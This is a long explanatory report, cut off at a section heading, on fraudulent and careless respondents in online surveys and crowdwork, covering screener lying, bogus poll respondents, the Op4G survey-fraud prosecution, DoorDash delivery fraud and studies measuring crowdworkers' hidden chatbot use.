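Careless respondents often follow a pattern instead of answering at random. Some give the same answer all the way down the page, and others alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree" to make the pattern less obvious. This can make unrelated traits look connected. Suppose nobody in a sample of 100 belongs to a gang or has an artificial limb, but ten people say yes to every question. Only those ten report either trait, and they all report both, so the two appear perfectly correlated.

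Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, tested for this with 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so answers to each pair should be negatively correlated. Kay gave the same survey to workers on MTurk, Prolific and Connect, a newer marketplace run by CloudResearch. One MTurk sample was open to all American workers, and the other only to those with more than 500 completed tasks and a rating above 95%. The table shows the number of pairs whose correlation was too strong to put down to chance.

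| Sample, 2024 | People | Pairs with a negative correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect | 100 | 21 | 0 |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| MTurk, open to all | 400 | 0 | 26 |
| Same sample after screening | 211 | 0 | 18 |
| MTurk, experienced workers | 600 | 0 | 26 |
| Same sample after screening | 232 | 1 | 7 |

The correlation between "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" was about −0.5 on Connect and Prolific, but +0.46 in the open MTurk sample. The only pair without a clearly positive correlation on MTurk was "I consider myself a Democrat" and "I consider myself a Republican". Kay suspects that workers answered this pair more carefully because they thought their answers might qualify them for future studies.

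A careless minority could produce this reversal. If sincere people's answers to two opposite statements have a correlation of −0.5, the overall correlation reaches zero when a third of the sample gives matching answers to both, assuming that both groups' answers are equally spread out. Above a third, it turns positive. Kay also checked each person's answers separately and found that close to half of the MTurk workers tended to answer opposite statements alike, while almost nobody on Connect or Prolific did.

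The screening removed people who answered faster than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to over half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. It excluded more of the experienced workers (61%) than of the open sample (47%). Even among the experienced workers who remained, the party questions were the only pair with a clear negative correlation.

Kay also asked participants whether they were a large language model. In the open MTurk sample, 37% said yes and 27% answered "English", apparently thinking the question was about the language they spoke. These answers suggest that people agreed out of habit or misunderstood the question, so they are poor evidence that a language model was taking the survey.

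### How far researchers were to blame

Webb and Tangney (2022) recruited 529 people on MTurk for a survey that took 45 to 50 minutes. In *Too Good to Be True*, they judged that less than 3% of the responses came from real people giving usable answers, and blamed bots for the rest. But only 140 people were eligible, passed a quiz on the consent form and finished the survey. Of these, 16 failed an attention check, leaving 124, and later exclusions reduced the number to about 14. Most of the losses came before the attention checks, and someone who is ineligible or gives up on a long survey is not necessarily a bot.

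In *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) object to treating these raw numbers as a measure of bots. Sulik thinks the pay was too low for such a long, dull survey, and that even people who are trying hard have lapses of attention. He told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data is likely junk, depending on the platform.

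There is good evidence that careful recruitment helped in 2018. In Moss and Litman's study, the 100 workers whose locations raised no suspicion gave consistent answers and reproduced two classic findings about moral choices and number estimates. Chmielewski and Kucker found that screening could undo much of the damage. CloudResearch reported that work from server farms fell significantly in the month after it introduced its blocking tools, although it had a commercial interest in saying so.

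Many researchers still recruited carelessly. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* identified 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used MTurk, and two-thirds of them set no requirements for workers' records. Only one used Master workers, whom Amazon selected for consistently good performance. In the study's own experiment, at least 90% of Master workers passed all five attention checks, compared with fewer than 20% of other workers. The hardest check was rather strict, since it accepted only the strongest possible disagreement with the statement that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. But Master workers also answered much more consistently when a question was reworded.

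Trenge and Griffith, in *Master Turkers*, found instead that Master workers scored lower on reliability. The standard reliability score measures whether people answer related questions alike, so it can be misleadingly high for people who give every question the same answer. That might explain the conflicting results, or Master workers may have improved relative to everyone else over time.

Sulik's estimate of 5% to 10% does not fit MTurk in its final years. Kay used ordinary recruitment rules and screening, paid $8 an hour, and still got contradictory answers. By then, researchers who wanted good data from MTurk had to hire from a vetted group. CloudResearch had sorted about 165,000 worker accounts and blocked about 65,000 of them, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*.

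Kay proposed in 2025 that researchers stop using MTurk, and the Association for Psychological Science described it in 2026 as out of favor. A preprint that the Association cites found that 40% of MTurk respondents failed tests meant to detect AI, far more than on Prolific or CloudResearch. Amazon closed MTurk in September 2026. The political scientists had warned in 2020 that if researchers moved to another platform, the people faking their locations would probably follow. Litman's team traced most of the bad data on both MTurk and Lucid, a marketplace that sells survey respondents from many panels, to fraudulent users outside the United States.

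## People who claim to be whoever a paid study wants

Workers can lie about more than living in the United States to get into studies that would otherwise exclude them. Researchers also pay for the answers of smokers, cat owners or people over 50, whom they usually find with a screener, a set of opening questions like those on opt-in panels. Even people who would answer the rest of the survey carefully may lie to get past the screener, and they can often tell from the invitation which answer will get them in.

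Researchers announce their requirements partly out of fairness, because workers resent spending unpaid minutes on a screener before learning that they do not qualify. Workers also learn the requirements from one another. *MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (Wessling, Huber and Netzer, 2017) quotes a forum post telling other workers that they had to be in a romantic relationship to pass a certain screener. Others guess. In a study for regular customers of burger restaurants, 1,754 people passed a three-question screener, 149 of them after more than one attempt. Another 100 tried repeatedly and never passed.

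### The same workers, asked twice

To measure this kind of lying, researchers need to know what people say when nothing depends on the answer. Wessling and colleagues began with eight surveys of 1,108 American MTurk workers, which asked about age, sex, religious upbringing, pets and sports equipment, among other things, and paid the same whatever the answers. Later they invited the same workers to studies that were open only to people with a particular characteristic, and counted the paid participants who had changed their earlier answer to get in. In most of the studies, they also asked other workers from the same group the eligibility question without excluding anyone.

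| Requirement | Workers who met it in the first surveys | Paid participants who changed their answer to qualify | Workers who changed their answer when there was no screener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | Not tested |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | Not tested |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Is 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Was raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
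| Is female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

Honest mistakes can't explain much of this, since hardly anyone's answer changed when there was nothing to gain. The 83% for kayaks excludes seven people who said they had bought one in the meantime. In most studies the comparison group took part later and excluded anyone who had done the screened version, so it may have contained more honest people. But in the study for women, the researchers assigned workers to the two versions at random and still found a difference, 25% versus 0%. The participants lied even though a consent form had warned them that researchers could link their answers across studies.

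The impostors also distorted the results in different directions, so a researcher who knew what share of the sample was fake would still not know which way to correct the results. The people posing as over 50 were 33 on average, and they were less likely than real over-50s to turn down all the fiber supplements offered (8% compared with 25%). Men posing as women liked a pink phone case more than real women did, apparently because they were guessing what women want. People who falsely claimed a Catholic upbringing agreed less with a statement by the Pope than real Catholics did, perhaps because they were giving their own opinion.

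In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) found across four MTurk studies that a substantial number of participants misrepresented their demographics or possessions when a study stated its requirements. People also lied when they had to infer the requirements, either from having been turned away once or from having taken similar studies before.

### How a few liars outnumber the people a study wants

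The full title of Chandler and Paolacci's paper says that most answers to screening questions can be honest while most participants are impostors. This happens when the characteristic is rare. Suppose 1,000 workers see a study for kayak owners, 70 of them own a kayak and take part, and 10% of the other 930 lie. The study then gets 70 real owners and 93 impostors, so 57% of its participants are fake, although more than 90% of the workers told the truth. If the study wants people with a dog or a cat instead, 700 workers qualify and only 30 lie, which makes 4% of the participants fake. If a share *a* of workers qualify and a share *d* of the others lie, then:

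share of impostors = *d*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*a* + *d*(1 − *a*)]

Wessling and colleagues report deceit by 49% to 89% of the people who were in a position to misrepresent themselves, with the highest figure in the kayak study. They got the 89% by dividing the share of impostors in that study (83%) by the share of all the workers who had no kayak (93%). A result of 100% would mean that people without kayaks were as common in the study as in the whole group, so the screener had made no difference. About 13% of the people without a kayak lied (about 121 of roughly 930), not 89%, and some of the rest may never have seen the invitation.

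The share of impostors depends on more than how rare the required trait is. Workers over 50 were rarer than workers with both a dog and a cat, yet the study for over-50s had a smaller share of impostors. Wessling and colleagues suggest that people lie more readily about possessions than about fixed traits such as age.

### Impostors in health research

Medical studies often need patients with one particular condition, who are rare among crowdworkers. One of Wessling's co-authors, Joel Huber, had worked on two studies meant to help patients explain to their doctors what they want from treatment. One, on lung cancer treatments, was for smokers over 50, and the other, on shoulder dislocation, was for active athletes under 35. Nobody could honestly qualify for both, but 17% of the participants in the cancer study had the same worker account numbers as people in the shoulder study. Comparing account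 numbers would miss anyone who lied to get into only one of the studies.

Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports a University of Pennsylvania study in which between 10% and 23% of participants lied about their eligibility for a paid survey on flu vaccination. Even small payments led some people to lie. These rates are lower than most in the table above, but still high for research where the false answers concern medical history.

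When Oded Netzer, another co-author, wanted people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews, almost 900 workers started the study. All but 33 dropped out when he asked for a screenshot as proof. Many had presumably lied, although some real reviewers may not have wanted a stranger to see their account.

Researchers can also disguise what they are looking for by including it in a longer list. According to Wessling and colleagues, Chandler and Paolacci showed that this reduces lying. But a worker who can't tell which product on the list matters can claim to own all of them.

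### People who say yes to everything

The habitual agreement that Kay found on MTurk also occurs on opt-in panels. Researchers at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, use the term "bogus respondents" for people who answer without regard to the truth so they can collect the reward.

Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, gave the same questionnaire to more than 60,000 people from six sources in the spring of 2019. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers that had nothing to do with the question, or approved of everything they were asked about. By this definition, 7% of respondents from a crowdwork site were bogus, as were 4% to 6% of those from three opt-in panels. The figure was 1% in each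 of two panels that people can't sign themselves up for, because members are recruited from a random sample of home addresses.

Common checks missed most of the bogus respondents. An attention check asked people to choose "Silver", and 84% of the bogus respondents did. 87% passed a test for answering too fast, and 76% passed both. Many tried quite hard to look acceptable. When the survey asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, 117 people pasted in text from online biographies of George Washington, which they found by typing the question into a search engine. On the crowdwork site, bogus respondents typically took nearly 12 minutes, compared with about eight for everyone else. Looking for repeated IP addresses would also have missed most of the repeat respondents, since 172 suspected duplicates came from 150 different addresses.

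These people bias survey results toward approval. In the whole study, 78% of bogus respondents approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law, an unusual combination among Americans. Part of this follows from the definition of a bogus respondent, which includes anyone who approved of everything. But when Kennedy and colleagues set those people aside, 80% of the remaining bogus respondents who had taken the survey repeatedly still approved of the health care law. Some wrote "Great product" in answer to political questions, as if every survey were market research. Removing the bogus respondents lowered Trump's approval rating by one or two points on the opt-in panels and by four on the crowdwork site.

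Bogus respondents also tended to claim certain identities. Thirty percent said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all participants. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no American is. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 12% of respondents under 30 said yes. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of other respondents.

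Many of these respondents probably were neither young nor Hispanic, so the finding does not show that people in those groups answer dishonestly. Surveys often ask whether someone is Hispanic with a yes-or-no question, so a person who always says yes is recorded as Hispanic. Researchers also struggle to find enough young and Hispanic respondents, so people who claim to be either may qualify for more surveys.

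### The arithmetic of a rare belief

A small number of such respondents can make a rare trait look fairly common. Suppose 1,000 people take a poll and 50 of them say yes to everything. Of the other 950, 0.5% really have the trait, which is about five people. The poll gets about 55 yes answers and reports a rate of 5.5%, eleven times the true one. About nine in ten of the yes answers are false. If a share *b* of the sample says yes to everything and a share *t* of the others truly have the trait, then:

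reported rate = *b* + (1 − *b*)*t*

A larger sample doesn't help, because the share of false answers stays the same. The same 50 people distort the result much less when the trait is common. If half of the others have it, the poll reports 52.5%. This helps explain why opt-in polls can predict elections about as well as other polls but still be badly wrong about how common unusual beliefs are.

The error is larger when many bogus respondents claim to belong to the same small group. If 25 of the 50 bogus respondents say they are Hispanic, and the sample contains 100 people who really are, a fifth of the supposed Hispanic respondents are fake, compared with 5% of the whole sample.

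In December 2023, *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news, but Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) says it was almost certainly wrong. Pew repeated the question word for word in January 2024 with 5,140 members of its randomly recruited panel. Only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. Pew objected to the wording because some people may not understand "is a myth" and people tend to agree with statements when unsure, but both surveys used it.

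By the formula, a true rate of 3% would appear as 20% if about 18% of the young respondents agreed with everything. Pew has found a similar share elsewhere. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a 2023 comparison in which 15% of opt-in respondents under 30 said yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions. That many bogus respondents could explain most of the difference between the two Holocaust results.

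Bogus respondents explain another result from the same poll less well. The poll found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. Even if every bogus respondent chose an answer opposed to abortion, they would have to make up about a third of the young sample to produce that gap. Either the poll had more of them than the Holocaust answers suggest, or its sincere young respondents were also unusually opposed to abortion.

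### Removing the fakes can make a poll worse

Mercer's own study tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from a survey of 11,114 people recruited through the Lucid marketplace in the days after the November 2024 presidential election. The first was to ask four questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes. Researchers have used similar traps since at least the 1970s, when, according to CloudResearch, they noticed people claiming to take drugs that did not exist. In Mercer's survey, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% that they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% that they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% that they used a social network Pew had made up. In total, 18% gave at least one such answer.

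The second method was CloudResearch's automated screening, which combines a few test questions with checks on the respondent's device and location. The third was to ask for a name and home address and keep only people who appeared in a national voter database.

| Method | Respondents removed | Remaining people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Remaining people who gave a problematic written answer | Reported presidential vote |
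| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No screening | 0% | 7% | 12% | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | Harris ahead by 3 points |
| Automated screening | 48% | 2% | 5% | Harris ahead by 6 |
| Voter records | 64% | 12% | About 12% | Harris ahead by 7 |

The trap questions look best on the yes-saying measure partly because they removed people for saying yes. The written answers are a fairer test. On those, the automated screening did slightly better than the trap questions but discarded more than twice as many respondents. Some of those it discarded were probably sincere, but nobody knows how many because Pew had no independent record of who was genuine.

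Checking names against voter records did the most damage. About half the respondents refused to give their details, and only 3% of those who refused were habitual yes-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Sincere people were apparently more protective of their privacy. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though those details may have belonged to someone else.

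All three methods also made the election result less accurate. Trump won by about two points. Mercer attributes the loss of accuracy to bogus respondents' tendency to say they had voted for the winner, which had offset the panel's surplus of sincere Harris supporters. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, habitual yes-sayers favored Joe Biden by at least 34 points. An opt-in poll can therefore come close to the right answer by chance, when two errors cancel out.

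This survey counted people as bogus if they said yes to even one trap question, while the 2019 definition required more extreme behavior. The difference between 18% in this survey and 4% to 6% in 2019 therefore doesn't show that the problem tripled. The share of people who said yes to at least ten questions was 8% in the 2023 comparison and 7% in the late 2024 survey.

### The British church revival

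In April 2025, the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which used YouGov surveys to claim a striking recovery in churchgoing. The report said that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly in 2024, up from 8% in 2018, with a rise among the young, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. Shortly before Easter 2026, after outside researchers had questioned the result, YouGov said that some of the 2024 responses were fraudulent, and the Bible Society withdrew the report.

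YouGov said the fraudulent responses were concentrated in the groups the survey had emphasized, and were numerous enough to change the key result by a few points. The survey had set targets for young people of particular ethnic backgrounds. YouGov said such groups attract fraudsters, who expect more surveys and rewards, and that the panel has fewer genuine members in those groups to outnumber them. Mbakwe also reports in *'Frustrating and disappointing’: Apology as ‘quiet revival’ stats found to be flawed* that, because of human error, staff had not activated several of the systems that filter out people who are abroad, answer repeatedly or rush through.

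The reported rise was only four points, so an error of a few points could account for most of it. If real attendance had stayed at 8%, fake churchgoers making up a little over 4% of the sample would have produced the reported 12%. But YouGov has not said that the whole rise was false. It says it can't calculate the full effect because some of its newer checks don't work on old data. It promised a new survey, with fieldwork by early summer 2026.

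The Bible Society blamed YouGov and still insisted that Christianity in Britain was growing again, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). *No revival in sight*, by the British social research institute NatCen, reports that church attendance remains below its pre-pandemic level. The fraud means the survey can't be used as evidence of a revival, but it doesn't by itself show whether there was one.

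The Bible Society had been cautious for a client. In a statement quoted in The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, it said it had delayed publication for three months while its researchers questioned YouGov about weighting, sampling error and changes in the panel. But it had no access to the systems YouGov used to detect ineligible respondents, as YouGov confirmed, and had to take the company's word that they were working.

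YouGov now says under 1% of its British panel members fail its fraud tests. That figure leaves out fraudulent members the tests miss. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, about three-quarters of the bogus respondents had passed both of the usual checks.

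## Prosecuted fraud: invented survey takers and invented deliveries

Executives at two American survey suppliers, Op4G and Slice MR, made up respondents on purpose, whereas YouGov let fraudulent respondents through by mistake. Four of the executives have pleaded guilty, and the court papers describe their methods in detail that researchers can rarely get from survey data.

An indictment contains prosecutors' allegations, which the defendants may still contest. A plea agreement is stronger evidence, because the defendant accepts facts that the government says it could prove at trial. But it counts only against the person who signs it, and someone hoping for a lighter sentence has a reason to accept the government's figures.

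### The ant farm

The panel company Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", opened in 2010 and split each survey payment between the survey taker and a charity, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). In April 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* announced that eight people had each been charged with one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which means agreeing with others to cheat someone using electronic communications. According to the indictment, three senior leaders of Op4G decided in 2014 to raise its revenue by fabricating survey data.

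The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025) for Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at Op4G who became chief revenue officer of Slice. He accepted that he and others had recruited employees, relatives and friends to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary participants. They called these people "ants", the group the "ant farm", and the fake data "trade". The ants lived in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere, and most of the conspirators, including Stoudt, worked as ants themselves.

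The companies ran the ant farm much like a normal workforce. The organizers tracked each ant's progress by ID number, and ants were paid for every fake survey. The organizers also circulated spreadsheets in which each ant had a separate tab, with links for taking the same survey repeatedly.

The plea agreement includes an example of the coaching. On March 17, 2020, Stoudt emailed fellow executive Frank Hayden and three other people about a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who were on biologic medication. He listed the four kinds of patient the survey needed, including people who had stopped taking the drug and people who had never tried to fill the prescription. He also said that the survey had no open-ended questions and would probably take two to three minutes, though the official estimate was five.

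Although an honest panel manager might send a colleague much the same description, this one became instructions for fraud because its recipients were going to take the survey themselves. Knowing the four categories, they could supply whichever kind of patient the client still needed. They also wouldn't have to write any answers, and written answers are likely to expose people who take a survey repeatedly.

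The email gives a payout of $6, which was probably the payment for each completed survey. If so, an ant could earn $120 to $180 an hour while the surveys lasted. The first batch had only 50 surveys, so it would have paid $300 for about two hours of work.

### How the fakes passed the clients' checks

Some clients checked the data they bought. The conspirators knew the usual checks and prepared the ants for them, according to Stoudt's plea agreement and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market*.

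| What clients did | How the conspirators got around it |
| --- | --- |
| Asked screening questions to admit only the people they wanted | Told the ants how to answer |
| Threw out surveys completed too quickly | Told the ants how long to stay on each survey |
| Threw out repeated surveys from the same IP address | Encouraged the ants to use virtual private networks, which hide a person's real address |

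The conspirators also sometimes mixed fake responses with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". A client looking through a mixed file would find plenty of sincere answers, and a few odd ones would look like the carelessness found in every online survey.

Clients also had ordinary reasons to trust the company. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a prostate cancer survey in 2013, before the period covered by the indictment, and was pleased with the data. He also knew Hayden, who lived in his town, and Stoudt, who would stop by for burgers and talk about football. When Victorson needed participants for a mindfulness study in 2020, he hired Op4G again.

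Clients of other suppliers often know little about where their respondents come from. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Langer (2026) describes asking panel companies how they recruit. One said that people joined "by invitation", which turned out to include anyone who saw a banner advertisement on social media. A sales representative for another said its quality checks typically removed 3% of respondents. Langer had seen 15% or more removed elsewhere, so either that panel was unusually good or its checks were lenient. That second company, not the client, decided which bad responses it would replace.

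### Why a supplier would invent respondents

A panel company is supposed to catch dishonest workers before their answers reach the client. But if it charges per completed survey, it loses money on every response it throws out, and it can earn more by adding fake ones.

Suppose a client will pay $30 for each completed survey and wants 500 people with a rare illness, but the supplier can find only 100. An honest supplier bills $3,000. A supplier that pays ants $6 each to pose as the other 400 bills $15,000 and, after paying the ants, keeps $9,600 more than the honest one. According to Retraction Watch, Op4G's founders turned to the scheme because it was difficult to find people who met clients' requirements.

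The ants also didn't face the usual penalties for faking, lost pay and a lost account. They worked for the company that controlled the accounts, so they had no reason to fear suspension as long as they followed instructions. Only the client could catch them, and the supplier was helping them avoid detection.

An intermediary can also fake responses on a larger scale than one person with a few accounts. It receives the client's requirements and the survey links, and decides which responses to deliver. Requesters who buy through an intermediary therefore have to check it as well as the workers.

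### How much of the data was fake

Stoudt accepted that Op4G and Slice billed clients more than $10 million between 2014 and the beginning of 2025 for work "tainted" by fake responses. He also accepted that the companies used such responses to help generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years.

A client's whole bill would count as tainted even if ants supplied only 100 of the 1,000 responses in a survey, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the responses were fake. It would fit companies that added a few fakes to nearly every project as well as companies that invented most of their data.

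For sentencing, Stoudt and the prosecutors agreed to treat the loss as between $9.5 million and $25 million, a range taken from the federal sentencing guidelines. Stoudt also agreed to share liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution, though the judge can set different figures.

To convict someone of conspiracy, prosecutors have to show that people agreed to commit fraud and that the defendant willfully joined them. They don't have to identify the fake responses, so even if all eight defendants were convicted, a client might still not know which answers in its own survey were real.

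Prosecutors allege at least 64 victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several American universities, according to WZID's local radio report *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. Most of the companies' clients were doing market research, but the list prosecutors filed in court also includes Northwestern, Wake Forest and the University of Maryland, according to Retraction Watch.

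Academic researchers could not use the data because they could not tell how many of the responses were fake. Victorson called the FBI agent on the case, who told him that not all of Op4G's data were fake but that there was no way to know how badly his own were affected. He stopped work on a paper that was nearly ready to publish, collected all the data again and repeated the analysis. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held.

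That suggests his original sample was not mostly random answers, which would have weakened or hidden real effects. It may have contained few ants, or the ants may have answered plausibly enough to do little damage. This was one study, and other clients may have received much worse data.

In June 2026, the *Journal of Adolescent and Young Adult Oncology* retracted a 2023 paper on how social media can support young adults with cancer. Its authors could not confirm that they had received fake data, but no longer trusted their conclusions. A University of Chicago team used Op4G to collect data from 3,200 people for two studies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The university told Retraction Watch that it would take any appropriate steps.

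### What has been admitted

The scheme failed because of someone inside the company, Kristen Tripphahn, who joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022 and later wrote that she discovered the fraud about six months in. Op4G closed around 2022, but by then its leaders had set up Slice to take over the fake-survey business. The two companies' tainted billing continued until the beginning of 2025.

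| Defendant | Role | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frank Hayden | Senior leader at Op4G | Pleaded guilty on February 2, 2026; sentencing moved from May 12 to August 11 |
| Daniel Harriman | Senior leader at Op4G | Pleaded guilty on February 24, 2026; sentencing set for June 15 |
| Ryan Stoudt | Sales executive at Op4G, then at Slice | Pleaded guilty in March 2026; sentencing set for June 25 |
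| Frank Nappo | Senior leader at Op4G, then at Slice | Pleaded guilty, according to WZID |
| Archie Ignacio, Katarina Grubljesic and Strahinja Grubljesic | Alleged participants | Indicted |
| Arvind Iyer | Senior leader at SNWare, an international company | Indicted |

Hayden's new sentencing date comes from Langer. Retraction Watch reported on August 6, 2026, that Hayden and Stoudt had pleaded guilty, but it did not mention any sentence, although Stoudt's original sentencing date had passed. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have agreed to recommend that Stoudt receive the lowest sentence in the guideline range.

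The charges against the last four people in the table remain allegations unless they plead guilty or a court convicts them. Stoudt's plea agreement lists Ignacio and the Grubljesics as participants, but his plea doesn't establish their guilt. The facts he accepted don't mention Iyer, whom prosecutors accuse of joining the conspiracy by 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleges that Katarina Grubljesic continued the scheme through her own company after leaving Op4G.

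### Deliveries that never happened

Five people invented deliveries at DoorDash, an American delivery company, along with the customers who ordered them, so nobody was waiting for the food. When the customer is real, inventing a delivery should be harder than inventing a survey response.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced*, the group created fraudulent customer and driver accounts. They placed orders from the customer accounts and used insider access to DoorDash's computer systems to assign those orders to their own driver accounts. They then manipulated the systems so that DoorDash paid those accounts as if individual orders had been delivered hundreds of times.

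A delivery company can normally check what the customer and courier say against its own dispatch records. Here, the same people controlled the customer and driver accounts and could alter the dispatch records. No real customer was waiting for food, so nobody complained that it hadn't arrived.

Someone with a fake customer account and a fake driver account could invent a delivery, but would still have to pay for the order. The group made its money by getting DoorDash to pay for the same delivery many times, which required access to the company's systems.

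The scheme ran from November 2020 to February 2021 and cost DoorDash more than $2.5 million. One participant, Sayee Chaitanya Reddy Devagiri, was a DoorDash driver at the time, according to a May 2025 statement by the U.S. Department of Justice on his guilty plea.

This case is further along than the survey prosecution. All five defendants pleaded guilty, and a federal judge had sentenced them all by February 2026. Four received between 12 and 25 months in prison, and the fifth received time served. The judge ordered four defendants to pay $2,590,195 each in restitution and one to pay $2,127,216. These orders cover the same loss, so their sum is far more than DoorDash lost. Three defendants also had to forfeit about $938,000 in total.

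### Rented accounts and false photos

A courier can deceive a delivery company without an insider's help, for example by renting or borrowing an account from someone who has passed the company's checks. The company then sees the account owner's name and record while another person carries the food. Sharing the work may be within the rules if the company allows couriers to send a substitute, but otherwise the account is fraudulent, like those traded on MTurk.

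Renting an account is a lie about who is working, but the courier using it may still deliver every order properly. Renting does weaken the penalty for faking deliveries. A courier who pays for an account by the week stands to lose the remaining rent and any unpaid earnings, while the owner loses the record built up over months or years. An owner who rents out several accounts may not care much about losing one.

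An account holder can also be the victim. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Houston Residents Charged With Stealing DoorDash Delivery Workers’ Wages*, prosecutors announced charges against two people over an alleged scheme to steal delivery workers' earnings. If money disappears through a courier's account, the name on the account doesn't establish who took it.

The other way is to submit a misleading photo as proof of delivery. A courier could photograph the bag at the door and then leave with it, send a picture from an earlier delivery, or use an image generator to add a bag to a picture of the right doorstep. Looking closely at the photo might expose a generated bag, but not a courier who left with the real one, because that photo would be genuine.

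The phone's location helps the company catch a courier who never went near the address, but it can't show whether a courier who went there left the food. The customer can usually tell, but may lie to get a refund. If the photo looks right and the customer says nothing arrived, the company may have to judge from the past records of both accounts, and the courier's record is less informative if the account is rented. A requester with no customer to ask, such as an AI agent that pays a stranger after receiving a photo, would have even less evidence.

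### Why the cases give no rate of fraud

The two prosecutions involve organized groups, insiders and losses in the millions, partly because a case reaches court only if somebody discovers the fraud and prosecutors decide it is worth pursuing. A worker who invents answers to a $2 survey may lose an account but is very unlikely to face a federal investigation. Lone bogus respondents could therefore be far more common than ant farms and still almost never appear in court records.

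The number of suppliers that run ant farms is just as uncertain. Op4G's scheme had been going for about eight years when Tripphahn joined the company, and a supplier whose executives all kept quiet might never be caught. Langer quotes industry observers who called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and said that everyone in the business knew such things were happening. They may be right, but court records of two suppliers that confessed or were convicted don't show how many others did the same.

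## Workers who secretly use language models

The executives behind Op4G's ant farm needed employees and relatives to produce believable answers. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, one worker can produce them alone by pasting the question into a chatbot. LLM use here means having a large language model produce what a person was paid to produce. Estimates of how common it is range from 1% to more than 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things on different platforms.

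### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the first estimates of how common this is, around June 1, 2023. They paid MTurk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. An older study of how information gets lost as people pass it on had used the same task, so the team already had human summaries from before ChatGPT existed.

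The team trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on the original abstracts, 128 of the old summaries and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of test texts that were not in its training data. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

The team then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It rated 21 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to come from a chatbot, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to. The estimate of 33% to 46% reflects only the difference between these two cutoffs. The small sample adds much more uncertainty, with margins of error extending from 20% to 61%.

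The researchers also recorded what workers typed and pasted. Five workers typed their whole summary, and at the stricter cutoff the classifier correctly labeled all five summaries as human-written. This is only weak evidence that the classifier rarely mislabels human writing, because one that wrongly flagged one human text in ten would still label all five correctly 59% of the time.

Workers pasted some text into the other 41 summaries, but many of them had copied it from the abstract itself, which is lazy but isn't LLM use. Thirteen of the pasted summaries were more suspicious because they shared no long passage with the abstract. The classifier attributed ten of these to a chatbot.

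### A similar share on Prolific

About a month later, a larger team gave the task to 161 workers on Prolific. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) estimate that 33% to 35% of the summaries came from a chatbot, depending on how they counted. The article appeared in February 2025, but the data date from mid-2023, before ChatGPT could read images.

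53% of the Prolific workers pasted anything, compared with 89% on MTurk. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasting and 9% of the others. It had no information about who had pasted, so the difference is good evidence that it was detecting something real.

Both teams deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT. A third of these workers may have used a chatbot, but the rate could be far lower for a survey where people mostly tick boxes.

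### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

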